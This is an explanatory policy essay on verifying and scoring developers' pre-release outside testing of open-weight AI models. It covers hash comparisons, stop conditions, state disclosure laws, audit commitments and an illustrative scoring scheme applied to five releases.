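1. The evaluator computes the hash of every file it received. This includes the weights and the small files that control how the model divides up text and formats conversations, because they also affect its behaviour.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, in a fixed order, and computes the hash of the list. This gives it a single line of 64 characters that represents the whole model.
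3. It publishes that line before the release, or sends it to the rater. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, so the developer has little reason to object.
4. After the release, anyone can repeat the calculation with the published files. If the result is the same, the evaluator had exactly the files that the public got.

Downloading a model as large as Kimi K3 for one check would be slow. Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file, so a rater who trusts Hugging Face to have computed them correctly can compare the hashes in a few minutes.

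A match proves that the evaluator had the final files by the date it published the line, but not that it ran good tests or had enough time for them.

Comparing hashes is much less useful if the evaluator tested an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training finished. The hashes won't match, and the mismatch doesn't show how much the model changed, because changing a single number alters the hash as completely as another month of training would. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss used a near-final version, so its hashes would not have matched the published ones even if the two versions behaved almost identically. Splitting the same weights into a different number of files also breaks the match. A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the developer for an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the developer swapped the model.

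The evaluator can deal with this by repeating its most important tests on the final files. Suppose the earlier checkpoint completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If the final version completes 31%, the earlier results are probably still a fair guide, but if it completes 50%, they are not. Anyone can run this comparison after the release, but the evaluator should run it in the last days before the release, while the developer can still act on the result.

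A helpful-only version will never match the published model because its weights are different. If the evaluator retrains the model itself, it can record the hash of the files it started from. If the developer supplies the retrained version, the evaluator has to take the developer's word for where it came from.

Many evaluators never hold the files and only send requests to the developer's servers. They can save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, preferably with the probability it gave to each word, and later run the same prompts on the published weights. Close agreement suggests the evaluators tested the same model that was published, although differences in hardware or settings can change the results slightly.

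Encrypted computing may eventually offer a better check. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on hardware that encrypts its memory, using questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons keeps in reserve. This setup lets an evaluator test a model without receiving the weights or revealing the questions. In principle, the hardware could also record the hash of the model it runs. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that secure enclaves (protected areas inside a computer) require all parties to be online at once.

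The researchers who ran the Gemini test knew of no case in which a developer had given an outside evaluator unencrypted frontier weights so that the evaluator could keep its questions secret. A developer that plans to publish its weights in two weeks has much less reason to refuse an evaluator this access.

### Checking whether the findings could have changed the release

The best evidence that testing could have affected a release is a stop condition that the developer published before the results came in. An archived copy proves the date. If the developer wants to keep its threshold private until after the release, it can publish a hash of the document first and the text later, so anyone can check that the wording hasn't changed.

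The developer should add a long random string to the document before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess a short text and confirm the guess by computing its hash. The rater should also insist on a single document. Otherwise, a developer could publish hashes of both a strict condition and a lenient one, and later reveal whichever suited the results.

The rater also needs a record of what changed. It should show that the finding came first, then the change, then the release. The tester should be able to confirm that its finding led to the change. Hashes taken before and after can show that the developer altered the files, but not why.

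Raters can best check the steps by reading the record itself, not only the company's description of it. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had explained why it did not adopt some of the outside recommendations on gpt-oss, but its model card gives reasons for only three of the eleven it declined. This record is still better than what most developers publish, and its detail makes the gap visible.

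If the tests found nothing alarming, the developer may have no change to record. The stop condition is then almost the only evidence that the developer would have acted on a bad result.

### Why testers may not be able to answer

Confidentiality agreements can prevent a tester from answering even basic questions. In the contract excerpts OpenAI published, confidential information includes the agreement's own terms, so a tester may need permission to tell a rater what it agreed to. In one excerpt, the restrictions end after two years, except for trade secrets. That is too late for a current rating, but it could allow someone to correct an old one.

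The developer may also control the public account of the findings, as Google does. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system cards, although it lets evaluators check the summaries for accuracy. An evaluator can reduce doubt about its report by stating what the company's review changed. METR did this for its report on GPT-5, writing that the review had led to no changes in its "conclusions, takeaways or tone".

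Payment can also make companies' survey answers hard to compare. In its 2026 answers, OpenAI listed only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to the company and no material commercial dependency on it. It didn't list Apollo Research, SecureBio or Irregular under either heading. Paid work can be honest, and companies pay their financial auditors too. But the survey's main question is about organisations with no financial ties, so if two companies both paid their testers, one might answer no for that reason while the other answers yes. A rater should check separately whether a test happened and who paid for it.

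OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer to keep their full findings private, including in some tests by the government institutes CAISI and UK AISI. A rater who gets no reply from an institute should therefore record the test as unconfirmed, not as false.

Developers could solve much of this verification problem by signing a standard waiver that lets every tester confirm that a test took place, when it happened, which version was tested, and which risks it covered. These facts are unlikely to reveal a trade secret or help anyone build a weapon, so a developer that refuses to sign the waiver is choosing to leave its claim unconfirmed.

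### What state laws add

Three American states have made part of this disclosure a legal duty. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, each law requires a large frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

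A developer takes a greater risk by making a false statement in a report required by law than in a voluntary survey. But the law requires only disclosure, not testing, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. For open-weight models, the report may also be due before outside testing ends. If a hosted preview counts as deployment, the report is due when the preview opens, and testing may continue for weeks after that.

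The laws cover fewer open-weight releases than their wording suggests. California's duty applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia easily meet the revenue test, but some of their open-weight models may fall below the computing threshold. OpenAI reported that the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a generous 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip, that is 2.1 million × 3,600 × 10¹⁵, or about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. OpenAI would probably not have to produce such a report for a model of that size.

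A rater would have to check the revenue of a young company such as Thinking Machines before assuming that the California law covers it. Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai might meet both thresholds one day, but California could have trouble enforcing the duty against a company that publishes its weights from Beijing.

Illinois goes further and requires annual outside audits, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't tie payment to the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. Its report must describe its methods and any conflicts of interest, and state whether the developer substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer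 must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers the developer's duties under the section of the law that requires the disclosure about outside evaluators, so an auditor should be able to compare that disclosure with the underlying records. Raters cannot currently do this. However, the audit may come many months after a release, and a developer can give its evaluators very little time and still comply with the law.

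### The December deadline for hiring auditors

Auditors may start work sooner under a voluntary agreement with the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan in September 2026 that included independent audits but set no dates. In December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to several dates. Stan lists them and names SpaceX instead of xAI among the six companies. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

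The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports the same agreement but also relies on the White House, so neither report independently confirms the other. A statement from each company that names its auditor would be better evidence.

The auditors don't have to finish by any set date, so a rater will learn little at first even if all six companies meet the deadline. All of the companies except Anthropic have published open weights or belong to groups that have, but the agreement doesn't cover Thinking Machines, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

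Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the agreement a positive step in many ways but finds that it leaves AI governance questions unanswered. Some auditors are more worried about the lack of rules for their own profession. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Both pieces come from people at firms that could win business from stricter rules, but their concern is reasonable because a company that can choose any auditor may choose an undemanding one.

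Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest and that the government should make developers carry liability insurance (as summarised by MINT Lab, 2026). An insurer that would have to pay for the harm a model caused has its own reason to check whether the tests took place. Insurance might work especially well before an open-weight release, when the insurer could still demand more testing before it has to cover copies that nobody can withdraw.

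Standards for evaluators are at an early stage. Charnock and colleagues describe one, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. But AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access each situation requires, so two evaluators could both claim to meet it after very different tests. A rater can ask an evaluator whether it followed AEF-1 and where it fell short. For open-weight models, the evaluator could also give the hash of the files it tested, which would take very little extra work.

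## How should credit be divided among the steps?

Once a rater has confirmed which steps a developer took, it must decide how many points those steps are worth. It could give a yes-or-no point, grade the steps on a scale, give credit only for models above some level of capability, or ignore process and grade the model alone. Each option has a good argument for it, and the choice can change which developer scores highest.

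### Four ways to give credit

A yes-or-no point is the easiest to apply because two raters will seldom disagree about whether an outside organisation tested a model before release. Readers also understand the result at once, which is useful in practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) cites research involving 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, which found that an earlier scoring exercise gave social movements clear, newsworthy information.

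The drawback is that three days with a chatbot earn as much credit as a month with the weights. Points based on documents may also miss steps that took place. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards of 16 open-weight models or model families, and none mentioned staged deployment. One of the 16 was Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI first offered as a hosted service in 2022, but the paper they checked for it dates from 2021 and so couldn't have described that step. They also warn that their table doesn't analyse substance and isn't meant as a scorecard.

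Graded points can separate a thorough test from a superficial one. The most detailed published example is SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends because SaferAI thought telling nothing from almost nothing took more precision. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 54%. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with suggestions for improvement, so a company can see how to raise its score. The AI Safety Index also gives each company recommendations, but its reviewers grade only whole domains, so a company can't tell how much a single practice would add.

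Detailed scores can look more exact than they are. SaferAI acknowledges that it measures whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company could score well for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. Rankings also depend on what the rater counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave them 5% and 20%.

The case for tying credit to capability is that a careful release matters more when the model could do more harm. *Beyond the Binary*, a July 2025 paper by Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes opening models in proportion to their demonstrated safety. Most models could still be fully open. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific benefits would go only to credentialed researchers, as UK Biobank shares medical data only with approved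 users. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

The proposal is about what developers should do and doesn't assign points, but a rater could adapt it. The developer of a weak model would lose nothing by publishing on the first day, while one at the frontier would need outside testing to earn a good grade. Tse and colleagues suggest a similar scale of duties:

| Capability compared with the best closed models | What the developer should do |
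|---|---|
| Higher | The most intensive evaluation before release, a third-party audit and continued monitoring |
| About equal | Standardised evaluations and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | A simplified evaluation, with self-governance by the community and industry |

The hard part is deciding which tier a model belongs in. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged as a possible weapons risk, with an update to DeepSeek-R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks and came out with few restrictions. The paper acknowledges that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests. A rater using general ability would put the two models in the same tier, but one using biology tests might not.

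Tse and colleagues add that an open-weight model should reach a danger threshold at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one, because people can retrain it. They also warn that a series of releases, each just under the threshold, can add up to a large increase in risk. A rater using tiers would therefore have to review the threshold regularly, and would still need every developer to test enough to show which side of it a model is on.

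The argument for giving no credit for process is that harm comes from models rather than from missing procedures, so a rater should test the published weights and grade the results. The Future of Life Institute does something like this in its Current Harms domain, which covers demonstrated outcomes instead of commitments or processes. A developer can't improve such a grade with a pre-release procedure done only for show. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI test results in a common form, warns of a related danger it calls "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of good testing.

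For open weights, though, a grade based on outcomes comes too late to prevent harm, and it can reward luck. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of OpenAI's gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. If all three models prove harmless, the companies will get the same grade, although only OpenAI had shown good grounds for expecting that result. Process credit is useful because it can distinguish these cases before anyone knows the outcomes.

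### A worked scheme

The scheme below is illustrative and untested. It gives 0 to 2 points for each of five questions, for a maximum of 10.

| Question | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing: did the step come before the weights were public? | No | Only partly | Yes, and testers finished in time |
| Effect: could the result have changed the release? | No sign that it could | The developer linked the release to the findings but set no stop condition | The developer published a stop condition beforehand |
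| Access: was it deep and long enough? | Neither | One of the two, or both for only some of the main risks | Both, for the main risks |
| Independence: were the testers independent and free to publish? | The developer controlled the tests and the report | Outside testers had limited independence | Outside testers were free to publish |
| Proof: can outsiders confirm it? | There is only the developer's word, without names | Named testers or public dates give a rater something to check | The testers published their own work |

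"Deep" here means access to the weights, a helpful-only model or a version the testers could retrain. "Long" means about 20 business days.

Each score for the five releases comes with its reason. "Unknown" means that the public record doesn't support a score.

| Release | Timing | Effect | Access | Independence | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 2: partners did their research before the full weights came out | 1: OpenAI said findings might change its plan, but not which | 2: partners had the model for months and could train it | 1: partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish | 2: OpenAI named the partners, and Cornell's researchers published their work |
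| LLaMA | 1: the gate held for about a week | 0: Meta named no decision that research could affect | 1: researchers had the weights, but only briefly before the leak | Unknown: it isn't clear who tested the model that week, if anyone | 1: the announcement and the leak have public dates, which don't show any testing |
| gpt-oss | 2: outside testing and review came first | 1: OpenAI had a danger threshold but didn't say that crossing it would stop the release | 1: SecureBio tested a retrained biology version, but OpenAI reported no direct outside test of the hacking version | Unknown: OpenAI hasn't published the terms for these testers | 1: OpenAI named SecureBio but summarised its results itself |
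| Inkling | 2: four organisations had early access | 1: the company considered added risk but had published no stop condition | Unknown: it didn't state how long or deep the access was | Unknown: it didn't state whether testers could publish | 1: it named the testers, so a rater can ask them |
| Kimi K3 | 2: the results came out four days before the weights | 0: Moonshot fixed the date and attached no condition | 0: the institutes ran only some cyber tests on the hosted model, within about a week | 2: two government institutes published their own report | 2: anyone can read that report |

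If the rater leaves out the unknowns, each release's score is the percentage it earned of the points that can be scored. The scores are 80% for GPT-2 (8 of 10 points), 67% for Inkling (4 of 6), 63% for gpt-oss (5 of 8), 60% for Kimi K3 (6 of 10) and 38% for LLaMA (3 of 8).

The scheme measures whether people with good access looked for problems in time, not how much harm a step prevented. The result for GPT-2 may therefore seem odd, since OpenAI's partners did look in time, but the last stage of the release withheld a capability that people could already download.

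Kimi K3's result shows a flaw in the scoring. Four of its six points come from a single fact, that UK AISI and CAISI published their own report, and there is no public evidence that Moonshot helped them. The six points fairly describe what outsiders knew before the release, but not how Moonshot behaved. A rater grading Moonshot's conduct might keep only the two points for timing, which Moonshot earned by opening the preview before publishing the weights. Kimi K3 would then score 20% and come last.

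Each model also needs its own score. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that Inkling's full weights were already available, while those of Inkling-Small would follow after testing. A single "Inkling" score for the whole launch could hide that difference in scheduling.

### How the order changes with the rules

The next table changes one rule at a time and keeps everything else the same.

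| Rule | GPT-2 | Inkling | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unknowns out | 80% | 67% | 63% | 60% | 38% |
| Count unknowns as zero | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| Give no credit without a published stop condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Exempt models that add no marginal risk | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | 60% | 38% |

Counting unknowns as zero moves Inkling from second place to fourth and Kimi K3 from fourth to second, with no new information about either model. Leaving unknowns out had favoured Inkling because Thinking Machines disclosed less than OpenAI about its testers' access, and the missing answers dropped out of the calculation. A company could exploit that rule by disclosing only flattering facts.

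Counting the unknowns as zero has the opposite fault, because it assumes that a test nobody described never happened. Inkling's two unknowns are worth up to four points, so its true total could be from 4 to 8 out of 10. At the top of that range, it would tie with GPT-2. The rater should first publish the range, then ask Thinking Machines for the missing facts, and count the unknowns as zero only if the company doesn't answer after a fair chance to do so.

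If credit requires a published stop condition, every score drops to zero. This rule gives developers a clear target and follows from the main reason for testing before release, which is to be able to act on the result. But it gives OpenAI, which had outsiders test a retrained model, the same grade as Meta, which lost control of LLaMA after a week. A softer rule would accept any stated link between the findings and the release. GPT-2, Inkling and gpt-oss would then keep their scores, while Kimi K3 and LLaMA would get zero. The softer rule is better for past releases. For future ones, a rater could announce the strict rule a year ahead, since writing a stop condition takes very little effort.

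If models that add no marginal risk are exempt, only Kimi K3 and LLaMA remain to be compared, and Kimi K3 ranks higher. Kimi K3 is not exempt because it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest hacking model people could already download. LLaMA remains because a rater would need to compare it with the models available in early 2023 before exempting it. GPT-2 is exempt if judged in November 2019, when OpenAI released the full weights and a comparable model was already public, but not if judged in February, when OpenAI began withholding them.

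The exemptions for gpt-oss and Inkling rest on weaker evidence. The one for gpt-oss depends on OpenAI's own comparison with rival models, and the one for Inkling depends on Thinking Machines' own tests and its summary of four outside tests. Granting an exemption on the developer's word would excuse the company from outside testing just when its claim needs an outside check. An exemption should therefore require at least a short independent test of a version of the model that does not refuse requests. An exempt model should go unscored rather than get full marks, because evidence that a model is weak does not show that its developer is careful.

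*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), a scoring guide for countries' AI rules, advises against interpreting small differences between scores until the rater has tried other weights and other rules for missing data, and knows how well its evaluators agree. The four-point gap between Inkling and gpt-oss means little because it reverses when unknowns count as zero.

That guide also recommends measuring agreement before the evaluators discuss their scores. It suggests weighted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and treats small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Evaluators could easily disagree here. Thinking Machines got one point for effect because it considered whether publishing Inkling would add material risk. A stricter rater could give it zero, reasoning that a standard without a threshold wouldn't have stopped anything. That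 one change would lower Inkling's score to 3 of 6 points, or 50%, and move it from second place to fourth.

### What points can reward by mistake

Once developers know about a scheme, some will look for the easiest way to earn points, which is a token delay. A company that needs two weeks to prepare its servers can announce a two-week safety review and do nothing more. The illustrative scheme gives no points for the length of a delay, so the company would have to show that someone tested the model and what they found.

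A list of the tests the developer repeated during the delay is also useful. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change in the training data, later training, architecture, tool use or release mode. Moving from a hosted service to public weights is a change of release mode. If a developer held a model back for two weeks before releasing its weights and repeated no tests, the rater has good reason to treat the delay as a scheduling decision. A rater could ask Z.ai for a list of the tests it repeated during its two-week delay with GLM-5.3.

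Friendly testers are harder to deal with. A developer can pay an organisation that rarely finds anything serious and accurately describe it as independent. MINT Lab reports a proposal that "auditees can pay but not select", perhaps with money from a pooled industry fund. This would remove a tester's reason to please a particular client. Someone would still have to assign the testers quickly, because an open-weight developer may plan to publish within weeks. Until such a system exists, raters can compare a tester's record across clients. If a tester has examined ten models and never reported a problem that its clients had missed, its approval should earn a developer less credit.

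Raters can have ties to developers too. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and then ranked it third of twelve. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning, so readers can check the score. A rater that hasn't disclosed its own ties is in a weak position to deduct points for testers' ties to a developer.

Double counting can happen without any bad intent. Suppose a rating has separate two-point items for staged release, hosted access, early access for defenders and outside testing. Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 could earn up to eight points across all four. A developer that privately gave testers the weights for a month and then published them in one step would get two, although its testers had more time. A rating can avoid this by listing each event once, with its dates, and giving it points under only one heading. If the same two weeks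 also gave defenders time to install protection, that is a separate result, which should earn its own points only if there is separate evidence for it.

Credit for process can also favour rich companies. OpenAI's worst-case study assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, which a small developer can't match. Large companies also publish more, which SaferAI gave as a reason for scoring only safety frameworks, not model cards or research papers. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that programmes for vetted users need continuing money, monitoring and infrastructure, but argues that developers who believe in openness should be prepared to pay.

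It is less clear how much effort outside testing requires from a developer. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Anthropic described its work with METR as needing significant scientific and engineering support, without explaining why. The post expresses doubt that it is difficult to give testers ordinary access and a version without safety training. Giving testers the model files should be even easier for an open-weight developer, since it is already preparing them for public release. Testers would then need their own computing power, which someone has to fund.

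The Future of Life Institute applies the same standards to companies of every size. This makes sense because a downloaded model can do the same damage whether it came from a start-up or from Meta. Lower standards for small companies would also encourage large ones to publish through small partners. It is better to reduce the requirements for weak models, whoever makes them. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers that haven't reached the frontier, begins with low-cost evaluations and plans for stronger safeguards before a model develops hazardous capabilities. A small company could receive full credit for such a plan while its models remain weak, and would need deeper testing as they become more capable.

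Raters should also give credit for different ways of achieving the same result. A scheme that requires a hosted preview would penalise a developer that gave testers the weights privately, even if the testers learned more that way. SaferAI handles some cases like this by taking the higher of two scores. A company that doesn't run robust evaluations itself can still get full marks if it commissions them from others.

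### When a developer ignores a serious finding

Suppose excellent testers spend two months with a model, find that it would help novices build a biological weapon, and publish a report, but the developer releases the weights anyway. Under the illustrative scheme, the developer could lose both points for effect and still score 8 out of 10, the same score as GPT-2.

If a developer knew of a danger and published the model anyway, the rater could cap its points for process at, say, 3, however good the tests were. This is fair because testing before release earns credit mainly for giving the developer a chance to act, and this developer didn't use that chance. It arguably behaved worse than a developer that didn't know of the danger.

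A cap could discourage developers from testing, because a company that commissions no tests has no findings to ignore and so can never trigger the cap. This is a reason to set the cap above zero. A company that tested and ignored the findings would then keep 3 points, while one that didn't test would get none. The difference is small, but the tests would still have been useful, because the testers' report would have warned everyone else.

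The cap needs a clear trigger, because testers nearly always find something worrying. The Middlebury team showed that GPT-2 could produce extremist propaganda, and OpenAI may well have been right to continue the release anyway. The clearest trigger is a model crossing the developer's own stop condition. But a developer could escape the cap by never writing a stop condition, so the rater also needs an outside standard. Tse and colleagues, for example, recommend suspending a release when a model crosses red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks or biological threats. A rater could adopt published red lines and announce in advance that they apply to every developer.

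A developer should be able to avoid the cap by fixing the problem and having the testers confirm the fix. It could also show that people already have an adequate substitute, but an independent tester should check that claim, since a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to find one. A danger that careful testers missed and that was discovered only after release shouldn't trigger the cap, because the developer had no warning to ignore. It should still lower the rating for test quality if a competent team would have found it.

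A cap matters most when the rater combines everything into one number. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* shows its category results separately so that a high score for innovation can't hide a low one for safety. A rater could likewise publish separate grades for how well the developer looked for danger and whether it should have released the weights. The company that ignored the biological finding would get a high grade for testing and a failing grade for its decision, and readers could see that it knew of the danger when it released the weights.
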